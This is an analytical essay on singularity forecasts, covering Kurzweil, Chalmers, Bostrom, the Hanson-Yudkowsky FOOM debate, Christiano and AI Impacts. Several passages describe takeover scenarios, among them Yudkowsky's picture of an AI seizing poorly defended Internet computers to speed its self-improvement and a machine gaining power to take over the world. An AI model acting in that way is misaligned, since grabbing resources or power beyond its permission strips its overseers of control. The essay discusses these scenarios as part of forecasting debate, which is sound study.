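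Two things count in Kurzweil's favour. First, Epoch multiplies each chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works with, so a chip that gets faster by using shorter numbers shows no gain, even though AI models often run well on them. Second, the total amount of computing has grown much faster than its price has fallen. In Epoch's data, quarterly spending on AI chips rose about sixteenfold between early 2023 and late 2025, and the computing power sold each quarter rose about fortyfold, doubling about every six months. But most of that growth came from bigger budgets, which can't keep growing like this. Another sixteenfold rise would take yearly spending from about $196 billion in 2025 to about $3.1 trillion.

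### The bet on 2029

In 1999, Kurzweil predicted human-level AI by 2029. That forecast has held up far better than his forecast of cheap computing. According to the magazine Worth, the consensus at a Stanford conference on his claim was that human-level AI would take a hundred years.

Kurzweil's bet with Mitch Kapor gives the forecast a definite test, and *A wager on the Turing test* (Kurzweil, 2002) sets out the rules. Three judges each chat by text with four candidates, one computer and three people, for two hours per candidate, or 24 hours in all. Each judge then labels every candidate as human or machine and ranks the four from least to most human. To pass, the computer must convince at least two judges that it is human, and its median rank must equal or beat that of at least two of the three people. Even a machine indistinguishable from a person would sometimes fail the ranking by chance.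 The rules also exclude judges and human candidates with neural implants that enhance their intelligence.

Forecasters expect Kurzweil to win. On the Metaculus question *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (2020), 524 of them put the chance at 85%.

Machines have already passed easier versions of the Turing test. Dolan (2026), in *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans*, describes experiments by the cognitive scientists Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen. Each judge chatted for five minutes with a person and a language model at the same time, then had to say which was the person. When the researchers told GPT-4.5 to play an introverted young person steeped in internet culture, judges picked it as the human 73% of the time. When they told it only that it was taking part in a Turing test, judges picked it 36% of the time. They picked ELIZA, a simple chatbot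 from the 1960s, 23% of the time. In a replication with fifteen-minute chats, judges picked GPT-5 with a persona 59% of the time.

If the imitation were perfect, judges would have to guess, and would pick the machine half the time. Judges who pick it 73% of the time can evidently tell the machine from the person, but have the wrong idea of which is which. *The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* (2025) argues that a machine should never beat people at this game, and that such scores mean the experiment was not performed correctly. Jones and Bergen's judges looked for typing errors, gaps in knowledge and an informal tone, all of which a model can imitate when told to. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen says that the test is increasingly "measuring humanlikeness" rather than intelligence.

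Longer tests have given mixed results. In *A Rigorous Turing Test*, Temtsin, Kaber and Proudfoot (2025) followed Turing's instructions as closely as they could and set no time limit. Only one participant mistook the model for a person, and the researchers concluded that claims of a pass were premature. But they tested GPT-4, which was already two years old. In *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026), the researchers expected Finnish language and culture to expose a newer model. Over 36 games, the judges' final verdicts were correct 17 times, wrong 16 times and undecided 3 times, about what guessing would produce.

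A pass under the bet's rules would be stronger evidence than any of these, because two hours is long enough to teach the candidate a new game or return to something it said at the start. It would still not end the argument, since some people already accept that language models have passed but deny that they are intelligent, as Rapaport (2026) notes in *Has AI Succeeded?*. The conversation test is also a poor measure of how close machines are to matching people at research or engineering, because a machine could do either very well and still be easy to recognize as a machine.

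### Implants in late 2026

The merger itself is much further behind. A person first moved a computer cursor through a brain implant in 1998, and in April 2025 about 100 people worldwide were using such interfaces in clinical trials, according to Genetic Literacy Project's *100 people globally use brain-computer interfaces in clinical trials* (2025). The tracking site BCI Intel lists a similar number for early 2026, not counting more than 100 people who had electrodes on their brains only during surgery, though some of its categories may overlap.

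Neuralink, which Elon Musk founded in 2016, is the best-known developer of brain implants. It implanted its first device in January 2024 and had 21 participants two years later. Silverman reports in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* that in November 2026 the company said it had worked with more than 30. It also announced that the US regulator had approved a pivotal trial, a late-stage trial that can support an application to sell a device. China has moved faster. Platt (2026) reports in *Government Strategy Is Shaping the Global Brain-Computer Interface Race* that the Chinese regulator cleared an implant made by Neuracle in March 2026, the first invasive device for restoring movement or control to reach routine clinical use anywhere.

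Neuralink's implant has 1,024 electrodes on fine threads that a robot inserts into the cortex. About 85% of them failed in the first patient, Noland Arbaugh, according to *21 People Have Brain Chips. Here's What Actually Happened to Them* (Blackwell, 2026). Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* (2026), which relies on the company's own announcements, reports that threads had retracted from his brain and that the signal was better in 18 of the next 20 participants. The company compares its users with able-bodied people using a mouse, who transmit about 8 to 10 bits a second. Several participants have reached that range, and one passed 10 bits a second in his first week. Some have typed up to 40 words a minute by imagining movements of their ten fingers.

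An implant that works about as well as a mouse is a huge gain for someone who can't move, but it adds almost nothing for anyone else, and brain surgery is a lot to undergo for that. These figures also cover only data sent from the brain to the computer, and Kurzweil's merger needs a great deal of data sent the other way as well.

By Kurzweil's count, the brain has about 100 billion neurons, which is roughly 100 million for each electrode in the 2024 implant. If the number of electrodes doubled every year from 2024, an implant would have one for each neuron in about 2050, but nothing suggests that the number is growing that fast. A useful merger might need far fewer electrodes, but nobody knows how many.

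More threads also mean more damage, since each one displaces brain tissue. Inside BCI's *Neuralink is granted a US patent on a brain interface* (2026) describes one possible way to avoid this. Surgeons would lay neurons grown outside the body on the surface of the cortex, where they would grow into the brain. A camera or electrodes would read their activity, and light would send signals back. The living cells would do some of what Kurzweil wants from nanobots, but a patent doesn't show that the method works in people.

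Musk also talks about people and machines merging. Vance, who has followed Neuralink since 2018, says in *The Merge* that he can't claim to know how fast either implants or AI will progress. His caution seems better than extrapolating from thirty patients.

### Whether nanobots are possible

Nobody has built the brain nanobots that the merger requires. Kurzweil doesn't expect them until the 2030s, so this forecast hasn't failed yet. But it depends on manufacturing them by the billion, and chemists have disputed whether his preferred method is possible.

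Kurzweil relied on the American engineer Eric Drexler, who proposed "assemblers", tiny machines that would build objects by holding reactive molecules in exactly the right place. In 2001 Richard Smalley, who had shared a Nobel Prize for discovering a new form of carbon, argued that assemblers could not work, for two reasons. A chemical reaction involves many atoms around the point where a bond forms, and an assembler would need a finger to control each one. Because the fingers would themselves be made of atoms, they would not all fit. Smalley called this the "fat fingers" problem. He also thought that atoms would stick to the fingers and could not be released.

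Drexler answered that he had never proposed fingers for single atoms. Enzymes, and the ribosomes that build proteins in living cells, carry out precise reactions without them. The two continued the argument in *Chemical & Engineering News* in 2003. Smalley replied that enzymes work in water, and that chemistry in water can't make steel, silicon chips or most of the other things Drexler wanted. He asked what chemistry the assemblers would use if they worked without water. Drexler said that a machine could press molecules together in the right positions, so it would not need water to bring them into contact.

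Kurzweil sided with Drexler, and he was right that the "fat fingers" and "sticky fingers" problems don't rule out molecular machinery, because ribosomes are working examples of it. But ribosomes don't prove that dry, general-purpose assemblers are possible, and nobody has made one in the two decades since. The US National Research Council reviewed the question in 2006 and concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict what such systems would achieve, which still seems fair.

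Even a working assembler would solve only the manufacturing problem. The nanobots would also need power, and they would have to avoid the immune system and pass through capillaries barely wider than a blood cell without blocking them. They would then have to detect and alter the activity of neurons on the other side of the capillary wall. Faster computers would help design the nanobots, but people would still have to test them in living brains.

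### Whether the machine part would understand anything

Even if the engineering works, the machines may not understand anything. In 1980 the American philosopher John Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese sitting in a room with a book of rules. People outside pass in questions in Chinese, and he follows the rules to assemble answers so good that the people outside take him for a native speaker, though he doesn't understand a word. Since a computer also just manipulates symbols by rules, Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for it to understand anything either.

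Kurzweil replies that the man is only one part of the system. A Chinese speaker's brain understands Chinese although no single neuron does, so the man and the rules together might understand it too. He adds that rules good enough for real conversation would have to be as complex as a mind, so the picture of a man leafing through a book is misleading. Searle answered that the man could memorise all the rules and work outdoors, which would make him the whole system, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese.

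Appeals to intuition are unlikely to settle this dispute, and it has little bearing on what machines can do. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) includes Searle's paper among its five cases, but Searle grants from the start that the room's answers are perfect. Machines without understanding could still speed up technology as much as Kurzweil expects. The argument matters for the merger because, if Searle is right, people would be extending themselves with something that has no inner life. Kurzweil accepts that no objective test can detect consciousness. He says he will accept machines as conscious once they talk convincingly about their experiences, and he calls this a leap of faith.

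### Whether the merged person would be the same person

Kurzweil thinks a person is a pattern of information, which can survive a change of material much as a whirlpool survives a change of water. He saw a difficulty with this in his 2005 book, where he imagines that someone scans his brain while he sleeps and builds an exact copy. The copy would sincerely claim to be Ray Kurzweil, but the original would still be there in the morning and would not agree to die just because the copy existed. So having the same pattern doesn't seem to be enough to make the copy the same person.

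He then imagines replacing his brain a little at a time. No single step seems to end his life, yet the last step leaves a machine just like the copy. He replies that gradual replacement already happens to everyone, since the body constantly replaces its matter, and people don't think they die as a result.

The philosopher Susan Schneider questions this in her 2019 book *Artificial You*. She suggests that survival may require a continuous path through space and time as well as a pattern, which would rule out the copy but might allow gradual replacement. But Kurzweil wants to enhance the brain as well as replace it, and a pattern that changes enough is no longer the same pattern. Schneider warns that someone who merges with AI could end their own life without knowing it. She also points out that nobody knows whether chips can support consciousness, so the person's experience might fade as chips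 replace the brain, even if their behaviour stays the same.

Natural replacement is a weaker precedent than Kurzweil suggests, because the body mostly rebuilds what was already there. Growing up is a better precedent, since an adult thinks very differently from the infant they once were, yet few people regard the change as a kind of death. Derek Parfit, a British philosopher, argued that in such cases there may be no further fact about whether the person survives, and that what matters is how much of their memory, character and intentions carries over. Parfit's view is probably Kurzweil's best defence, but it makes survival a matter of degree, and a millionfold enhancement could leave very little of the original person.

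Critics also say that "merger" is the wrong word if the biological part ends up contributing almost nothing. But a small part can still direct the whole, as when the owner of a large company does a tiny share of the work and still decides what the company does. Kurzweil makes a similar point about the neocortex, which does most of a person's thinking but still serves drives from older parts of the brain. An artificial extension could serve the same drives. Whether "merger" is the right word depends on whether the whole would act differently without the biological part.

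Kurzweil answered that question at a conference in New York in 2013, when he said that the machine part would eventually model the biological part so completely that losing the biological part would make no difference. That may be true of how the whole behaves. But a complete model of a brain is a copy, and Kurzweil had already said that he would not agree to die just because a copy of him existed.

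## 2010 to 2014: Chalmers and Bostrom set out the argument

If the machine part of a merged person could eventually do all the thinking, the result of a merger would depend mainly on how far and how fast machines can improve. The philosopher David Chalmers took a similar view and concentrated on machines. In *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (Chalmers, 2010), he suspected that enhanced brains would be at best the first stage of an intelligence explosion, because biological tissue is slow and the brain's architecture may limit what can be added to it. He rewrote Good's argument as numbered premises, so that anyone who rejected the conclusion would have to say which premise was false.

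### Three premises

Chalmers uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as the average person. "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent person. "AI++", his term for superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument runs:

1. Unless a defeater intervenes, there will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, then unless a defeater intervenes, there will be AI+ soon after.
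3. If there is AI+, then unless a defeater intervenes, there will be AI++ soon after.

So there will be AI++, unless a defeater intervenes.

Chalmers uses "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades, so his timeline is far more cautious than those of Good, Vinge or Kurzweil. He wrote in 2010 that he would be surprised by human-level AI within three decades, though he thought it more likely than not before 2100. A defeater is anything that stops people or machines from using an ability they already have to create intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war or a ban. If the next machine is too hard to design, that doesn't count as a defeater. If it did, the conclusion would amount to little more than the claim that superintelligence will arrive unless something stops it.

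Chalmers mainly supports the first premise with brain emulation, simulating the brain's internal processes closely enough to reproduce roughly how a person behaves. He argues that the brain is a machine, since its parts follow laws, and that people will eventually be able to simulate it. The simulation would count as intelligent because the argument measures intelligence only by behaviour, so Searle's doubts about understanding don't affect it. An opponent could say that a nonphysical mind steers the brain in ways no machine can copy. Chalmers has some sympathy for dualism about consciousness, but he sees little evidence for that version. In *The Singularity: A Reply* (Chalmers, 2012), he answered commentaries on the first paper and guessed that emulating the cells and their connections might take until the end of this century, the remaining details of the brain another century, and the body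 and its surroundings a third.

Chalmers also argued from evolution, which produced human intelligence without foresight. People have foresight, so they should be able to produce intelligence much faster. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom objected that intelligent life might be an extraordinary fluke, and anyone who asks about it would still have to live on a planet where the fluke happened. Our existence therefore doesn't show that intelligence evolves easily. Chalmers thought that octopuses, which evolved their intelligence separately, were some evidence that it does, but he agreed to give the evolutionary argument a secondary role.

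The second premise depends on how people build the first human-level machine. Chalmers calls a method extendible if it is easy to improve and the improvements yield more intelligent systems. Ordinary reproduction creates human-level intelligence but isn't extendible. Emulation has a similar drawback, because greater accuracy can't make a copy more intelligent than the original brain, though fast copies of good researchers might soon find an extendible method. Machine learning is extendible, since developers can improve the learning algorithm or train the system for longer. To reject the premise, someone would have to believe that human intelligence is close to the maximum, or that people can design minds as intelligent as their own but no more so, and either would be a strange coincidence.

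### The proportionality thesis

The third premise is harder to defend because it requires more than a small step beyond the best human. Chalmers imagines a series of machines in which each designs a successor that is more intelligent by at least a fixed amount. The series depends on the proportionality thesis, the claim that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems.

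Suppose the best human designers have an intelligence of 100 and can build a machine with 110. That machine is 10% more intelligent than they are, so by the thesis it can design a machine 10% better than the best they can design, with an intelligence of 121. Chalmers describes a way the thesis could fail, in which the gains are 10%, 5%, 2.5% and so on. The table compares these cases with another, which is not from Chalmers, in which the second gain is half the first, the third is a third of the first, and the fourth is a quarter of the first.

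| Generation | Every gain is 10% | Each gain is half the last | Gains of 10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5%... |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 110 | 110 | 110 |
| 2 | 121 | 115.5 | 115.5 |
| 5 | 161 | 120.6 | 124.8 |
| 10 | 259 | 121.3 | 133 |
| 20 | 673 | 121.4 | 142 |
| 49 | 10,672 | 121.4 | 155 |

With steady gains, the 49th machine passes a hundred times human intelligence, Chalmers's example of a threshold for AI++. When the gains halve with each generation, no machine gets past about 121.4. Intelligence in the last column has no ceiling, but it takes about 620 generations to double and about 6 × 10^19 to rise a hundredfold. Diminishing returns can therefore prevent an explosion even if intelligence has no upper limit.

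The computer scientist Drew McDermott objected that a series of ever smaller improvements will reach a limit. Chalmers replied that his definition rules out such a series, because each machine must beat the last by at least the fixed amount. The reply is correct but doesn't help much, because McDermott can still ask whether a machine that meets the definition will always be possible. Only the proportionality thesis implies that it will.

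Chalmers's evidence for the thesis is thin. He says the difference in design ability between Alan Turing and an average person was relatively small, yet Turing designed a computer and the average person would have designed nothing of importance. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, objects that this is a single observation from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. Chalmers admits that he has no knockdown argument that AI++ is possible.

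Chalmers also has a fallback argument in case intelligence stops rising but speed doesn't. A machine might then do in one second what hundreds of geniuses did in five years on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. He thinks such a machine would be at least as far beyond people as people are beyond dogs. But Vinge had doubted that a dog's mind, however fast, would ever reach a human insight. Much of the Manhattan Project's time also went on experiments and on making uranium and plutonium, which a faster mind would still have to wait for.

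Chalmers printed a parody of Good's argument that a teacher in an audience at Berkeley had suggested. In the parody, people train a superteacher, who is better at teaching than any existing teacher. Training teachers is a kind of teaching, so a superteacher could train even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. Hardly anyone would expect this to happen. Chalmers suggests that people may not be able to train a superteacher, and that the limits of pupils' brains would probably make the gains shrink. Machine design may be different, since designers can change the machine's "brain" as well as what it learns. But the parody has the same form as Good's argument, so that form alone doesn't make an explosion likely.

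### Doing without a single scale

The table depends on intelligence being a quantity with a natural scale, which Chalmers knows many people would dispute. Even if intelligence is such a quantity, whether the proportionality thesis holds depends on the scale, as the growth of METR's time horizons did. On a logarithmic scale, the steady 10% gains in the table become shrinking percentage gains. Chalmers answers that the argument should use only scales that fit people's intuitive idea of intelligence. But those intuitions come from comparing people with one another and with animals, so they are probably a poor guide to a machine a hundred times as intelligent as anyone.

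His better answer is to replace intelligence with two specific abilities, G and H. G must be self-amplifying, meaning that people can build a system with more G than they have, and that each increase in G brings at least a proportionate increase in the ability to build systems with G. H is an ability people care about, and a large enough increase in G must always produce some increase in H. If both conditions hold and nothing intervenes, G and H both explode. For example, G could be programming ability and H some kind of scientific reasoning.

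The conditions only have to hold until H reaches the desired level. If G rises 10% a generation, a hundredfold increase takes 49 generations and a thousandfold increase takes 73. H can also rise in a different machine from G. For example, Chalmers doubts that better designers would be happier, but they might be better at designing happy machines.

This version is much easier to test, because researchers can measure how well a system programs. It also reveals another assumption, that different abilities improve together. People who are good at one kind of intellectual work tend to be good at others, but this may not be true of machines, and an explosion in programming ability could leave their other abilities far behind.

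### What could prevent it

Chalmers distinguishes several ways in which an explosion might fail to happen:

- Structural obstacles would leave no ability that amplifies itself far enough. People might already be near the upper limit of intelligence, they might be unable to build anything above their own level, or returns might diminish.
- Correlation obstacles would let an ability such as programming explode without improving much that people care about.
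- Situational defeaters are unfavourable circumstances, such as a global war or a shortage of energy or money.
- Motivational defeaters are decisions not to go ahead, whether people or machines simply don't want to create a successor or actively prevent others from doing so.

Chalmers considers diminishing returns perhaps the most serious structural obstacle, but he thinks the process is most likely to be stopped by motivational defeaters, in which people or machines choose not to continue. People might ban the research, though perhaps not for ever. An AI+ might also refuse to build a successor, either because its designers made it reluctant or because it realised that a more intelligent machine would not serve its interests. One AI+ that badly wanted successors would be enough to restart the process, but only if it came first, because existing machines might otherwise stop it.

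Chalmers discussed this with cadets and staff at the US military academy at West Point, who agreed that the US government would not try to prevent AI+, because a ban would make it more likely that a foreign power developed it first. This is a reason to doubt that one country would stop alone, but it doesn't apply in the same way to an agreement among several countries.

### Bostrom's equation

Somebody could accept all of Chalmers's premises and still expect the change to be gradual, because he allows decades for each step after human-level AI. Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, asked how long the passage to superintelligence would take. Bostrom, a philosopher who then directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, avoided the word "singularity" because people had used it in so many senses. He proposed this equation:

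rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the amount of design effort going into a system, weighted by its quality. Recalcitrance is the amount of that effort needed to raise the system's intelligence by one unit. If a team supplies ten units of effort a month and each unit of intelligence takes five, the system gains two units of intelligence a month. Bostrom calls the equation "merely qualitative" until somebody specifies how to measure these quantities.

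The effort comes from the system itself, the project that owns it and the rest of the world. At first the system contributes little. Bostrom uses the term "crossover" for the point when it begins to contribute more than the other two sources combined. After that, every gain in intelligence also adds substantially to the effort behind the next.

The result then depends on what happens to recalcitrance. In the simplest case, the machine does all the work, and a machine twice as intelligent supplies twice the optimisation power. If recalcitrance is proportional to I^q, where I is intelligence, the equation becomes

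dI/dt = k·I^(1 − q)

This is the growth equation dy/dt = k·y^p again, with p = 1 − q. In every case in the table below, intelligence starts growing at a rate that would double it in 18 months if the percentage rate stayed constant. Bostrom works out the case of constant recalcitrance and a version of falling recalcitrance, and the figures for rising recalcitrance extend his equation.

| As intelligence doubles, recalcitrance | p | Time to double | Time to rise a thousandfold |
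|---|---|---|---|
| halves | 2 | 13 months | 26 months |
| stays the same | 1 | 18 months | 15 years |
| rises by 41% | 0.5 | 22 months | 133 years |
| doubles | 0 | 26 months | about 2,200 years |

The first doubling takes between one and just over two years in every case, so the early stages would look similar. By the time intelligence has risen a thousandfold, the cases differ by millennia. If recalcitrance falls, there is a true mathematical singularity after about 26 months. In Bostrom's version, outsiders keep working on the system and supply half the effort at the crossover, so growth starts twice as fast. The next doubling takes 7.5 months, and intelligence becomes infinite after 18 months. He doesn't believe in the infinity either, and expects physical limits to prevent it.

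### Why he expected a fast rise

Bostrom thought the rise would "likely be explosive", taking from minutes to a few years, but he did not rule out one lasting decades or more.

The first reason is that optimisation power will probably grow. As a system nears human level, investors and researchers will put more money and work into it, and past the crossover it will add its own effort. Intelligence could therefore rise fast even if recalcitrance stays constant or increases moderately. This is the stronger reason, because it depends only on a promising technology and people who want to profit from it. But before the crossover, human effort can't keep multiplying for long, because budgets and the number of researchers are limited.

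The second is that recalcitrance might drop at around human level. Programmers might be missing a single idea, and finding it could take the machine from well below human level to well above it. A machine might also combine specialised methods with a general reasoning ability, in which case improving the general ability would raise the whole system's performance only once that ability had overtaken the specialised methods.

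Bostrom also describes "overhangs", resources that already exist when the machine becomes able to use them. One is computing power, which would let the owners run many more copies of the machine, or faster ones. Another is written knowledge. He imagines a machine that reads with the understanding of a ten-year-old, but fast enough to master the Library of Congress within weeks.

In the comments on *Superintelligence 6*, a page of an online reading group for the book, one participant found this part of the case weak because both overhangs had probably been used up already and could happen only once. The claim that they have been used up is right about written knowledge. Language models have already read much of the Internet in training, so they will not suddenly gain that knowledge when they reach human level. The claim is less convincing about computing power, because a company that has trained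 a system on a large cluster can use the same cluster to run many copies of it. A one-off gain doesn't keep an explosion going, but it could take a machine past the crossover.

Bostrom relied on the history of computing for the case in which recalcitrance halves with each doubling. If roughly constant effort had doubled computers' capacity every 18 months, each unit of capacity must have become easier to add. He conceded in an endnote that effort in the semiconductor industry had grown, but suggested that advances in software might make up for it. Growing effort would mean that recalcitrance fell more slowly than he assumed, though it could still have fallen. If effort rises tenfold while capacity rises a thousandfold, each extra unit of capacity takes about a hundredth of the effort it did before.

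A bigger problem is that hardware capacity isn't the same as intelligence. Thorstad argues that intelligence has grown much more slowly than hardware, so past hardware growth may not show that intelligence became easier to increase.

### What neither of them showed

Like Good's, both arguments depend on the returns to each improvement. In Bostrom's terms, these returns depend on the factor by which a machine's design work increases when its intelligence doubles, and the factor by which the next unit of intelligence becomes harder to gain. Percentage growth speeds up only if the first factor is more than twice the second. Suppose the next unit becomes 20% harder. If the machine does twice the work, the ratio of the first factor to the second is 1.67 and percentage growth slows down. If it does three times the work, perhaps because its owners have bought it more computers, the ratio is 2.5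 and percentage growth speeds up.

Chalmers and Bostrom had no measurements of either number because the machines did not yet exist. Bostrom wrote that the shape of the recalcitrance curve around human level was not yet well understood. He thought economists' growth models offered useful concepts but not reliable forecasts. *Rebooting the singularity*, a later defence of the hypothesis co-written by Tom Davidson of Forethought Research, combines evidence on progress in machine learning with a new mathematical model of when strong growth would occur. It also defends a weaker version of the hypothesis that would be nearly as worrying for safety.

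In his reply, Chalmers called the proportionality thesis the key issue and said the prospects for a full-blown singularity might depend largely on it. He had received 26 commentaries, from philosophers, AI researchers, a physicist and an economist among others, and was mildly disappointed that none had focused on the thesis.

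## 2008 to 2026: sudden jump or steady climb

Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson had argued about those returns two years before Chalmers's first paper, in a long exchange on the blog they shared. Their posts make up most of *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). They debated whether takeoff, the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence, would involve a discontinuity, a jump far ahead of the earlier trend. Growth can be extremely fast without a discontinuity, so Kurzweil could forecast a singularity and still deny that there would be any rupture.

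Yudkowsky expected AI to "go FOOM". *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* quotes a passage in which he uses this to mean that one system would, within weeks or hours, become far smarter than anything else around. Hanson's *Foom Debate, Again* describes the claim as being that a "small project machine in a basement" could become able to take over the world in a weekend.

### One project or many

Hanson asked readers to imagine UberTool, a company seeking investors. It has found a set of tools that help improve one another, and it plans to keep the improvements secret until it can enter and dominate most industries. He thought the closest real case was Douglas Engelbart, an American engineer who proposed in 1962 to build computer tools that would help his team build better ones. By 1968 the team could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing, but Engelbart lost most of his funding in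 the early 1970s and the team broke up. Hanson concluded that a few key ideas are not enough, because tools also need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

Hanson had made a related point in an earlier email, *Two draft papers*. Ideas move far more easily within one person's head than between people, yet most innovation comes from ideas that people share. An AI working alone would therefore need an enormous advantage to outpace everyone else.

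Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's tools had not done enough to improve the abilities of the people making them. An AI that rewrites its own methods of reasoning gets a better brain, which a computer mouse doesn't give its inventor. He also denied that many minds can substitute for one larger mind, since four chimpanzees don't add up to a human. These arguments answer the Engelbart example fairly well, but the improvements an AI needs might themselves consist of thousands of small insights.

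So far the record favours Hanson. The leading AI systems of 2026 came from large companies with huge computing budgets, and several had models of similar ability. But Yudkowsky was describing an AI that does the research itself and keeps the results, and that scenario has not yet been properly tested.

### How narrow is the keyhole?

Yudkowsky's *Hard takeoff* (2008) also gives a general argument for a sudden takeoff. He argues that when a machine uses its improvements to improve itself further, the process should either peter out or explode. A gentle takeoff would require exactly the right law of diminishing returns, which he compares to passing through a narrow "keyhole".

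A steady climb is possible under a wider range of conditions than he suggests. In the growth equation dy/dt = k·y^p, if growth starts at 10% a year, a thousandfold rise takes about 100 years when p is 0.9, 69 years when p is 1, and 50 years when p is 1.1. Even when p is 2, it takes about ten years. The starting speed matters as much as the exponent. One commenter on the essay pointed out that humans would set that speed, because they would do the early work on the AI and make parts for it.

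Yudkowsky's argument is stronger if the speed of improvement can jump, and he describes several ways it could. An AI whose planned improvements would take fifty years might take over poorly defended computers on the Internet, or rent more. Even if 10,000 times the computing power made it only ten times faster, those improvements would take five years, and each later one would have more hardware to run on. Like Bostrom after him, Yudkowsky thinks a few final changes to a design might be enough to cause a jump. He writes that the gap between chimpanzees and humans "lightly suggests" this, though he admits that evolution had time to make many changes. He most expects a jump when an AI can do AI theory as human researchers do.

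Yudkowsky didn't think anyone could calculate the path, because each irregularity would affect everything after it. A commenter objected that he therefore couldn't rule out a six-month takeoff. Yudkowsky replied that astronomers can estimate how small a gap an asteroid must pass through to hit the Earth without knowing its exact path. Astronomers can calculate the size of that gap, but Yudkowsky had only an intuition about how few paths would lead to a six-month takeoff.

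### Hanson's growth modes

Hanson started from economic history. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998, revised 2000), he fitted curves to 54 estimates of world output over two million years. He found three periods of roughly exponential growth, which he called modes, each over a hundred times faster than the one before. He compared the first with the growth of animal brains, which he treated as an earlier mode.

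| Mode | Output doubles every | Dominant from | Speed-up over the previous mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | about 150 times |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | about 250 times |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 | about 140 times |

The 6.3-year doubling time is the limit that Hanson's curve approaches. World output was actually doubling about every 15 years, which he attributed to the unfinished change from farming to industry. If another mode arrives and the speed-up matches one of the three in the table, output will double every 1.3, 2.1 or 2.3 weeks.

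*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes Hanson as expecting a gradual revolution, with inventions building on one another over decades or centuries. This description fits his account of how innovations spread, but hardly his forecast. In one of his illustrations, a new growth mode becomes noticeable in 2041, and by 2047 the economy has grown by a larger factor than in the previous two million years. He wrote in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity* that human-level machine intelligence could cause such a change. He and Yudkowsky mainly disagreed about whether one project or the whole economy would make the leap. Hanson thought the gains from the transitions to humans, farming and industry had been shared more equally each time, though he called these three events only a "weak" guide.

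They are also a weak guide to speed. Hanson's paper includes another model, which adds four exponentials. It fits the past almost as well as the version in the table, with an average error of 1.8% against 1.7%, but it splits the move to industry into two steps. The next doubling time could then be anything from about two and a half weeks to four years, and that upper limit is about ninety times the longest doubling time in the table's version.

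The dates are even less certain. One calculation with Hanson's preferred model put the next transition in 1976, 1996 or 2072, two of which had already passed. When he fitted the model only to data from before 1900, industry became dominant in about 2060 instead of 2020. In a December 2000 version, Hanson (2000) wrote only that the pattern "weakly suggests" a much faster mode within a century. Econlib (2008) quotes a later forecast that a speed-up of 60 to 250 times would cut the doubling time from 15 years to between a week and a month, but dividing 15 years by those factors gives about three weeks to three months.

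Growth may not have come in separate modes. In *Hyperbolic growth*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano lists how long each doubling of world output took from the year 0: about 1,000 years, then 600, 200, 100, 40, 40, 20 and 15. This looks more like continuous acceleration. But the next doubling took 20 years and the one after that is taking even longer, so recent growth fits neither continuous acceleration nor Hanson's model, in which the doubling time approaches 6.3 years. Hanson also tried a simple hyperbola, which had an average error of 10% and reached infinity in 2004. A commenter on *Does economic history point toward a singularity* warns that the data are so bad that sophisticated mathematics may add little to verbal argument.

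### What Christiano means by "slow"

In 2018 Christiano proposed a testable definition of slow takeoff. As AI Impacts quotes it, world output must double over a complete four-year interval before it first doubles in a one-year interval. Similarly, an eight-year doubling must come before a two-year one.

Christiano's slow takeoff is slow only by comparison with Yudkowsky's, which takes weeks or hours. Output that doubles in four years grows about 19% a year, compared with roughly 3% today, and growth then has to reach 100% a year. Bostrom used "slow" for a takeoff lasting decades or centuries, so much of what Christiano calls slow would be moderate in Bostrom's terms.

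Christiano sees the disagreement as mostly about what happens before anyone builds powerful general AI. In *Arguments about fast takeoff*, he says that weaker systems will already have radically transformed the world by then. If so, a slow takeoff would disrupt people's lives earlier than a fast one, although the final stage would come less suddenly. That stage could still be short, because later AI systems could do most of the research, as *Davidson on takeoff speeds* points out.

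World output may also be a poor early warning of this. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* divides the economy into a part that AI drives and everything else, and argues that the AI part could grow steadily but remain too small to notice until near the end. Suppose the AI part starts at 0.1% of the economy and grows at a constant percentage rate, while the rest grows 3% a year. If the AI part triples every year, the first four-year doubling of total output ends after about six and a quarter years, and the first one-year doubling starts two months later. This only just counts as a slow takeoff, because the four-year doubling ends before the one-year doubling starts. If the AI part instead grows tenfold every year, a one-year doubling starts after only 2.1 years, before any four-year doubling is complete, so the takeoff is fast.

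Yudkowsky objects to the measure. He thinks the economy could keep growing at about 5% a year until machines suddenly kill everyone, so output would never double in four years, let alone one. Even in a less extreme case, an AI system or its owners could gain decisive military or political power before the economy speeds up.

### Jumps in the history of technology

The research group AI Impacts looked for evidence in the history of other technologies. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, updated until 2020) covers 38 trends in about 21 areas, such as building height and the speed of messages across the Atlantic. The researchers chose these trends because they seemed likely to contain large jumps.

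They measured each jump in years of progress at the previous rate. Suppose a record stood at 600 five years ago and had been rising by 2 a year. If a new machine now reaches 800, it has made 100 years of progress in five, so the discontinuity is 95 years. They called a jump large if it was at least 100 years, and robust if it was clearly outside any plausible continuation of the trend. They found 88 jumps of at least ten years, of which 39 were large but only 14 were both large and robust. Ten events produced those 14 jumps, which occurred in 12 of the 38 trends.

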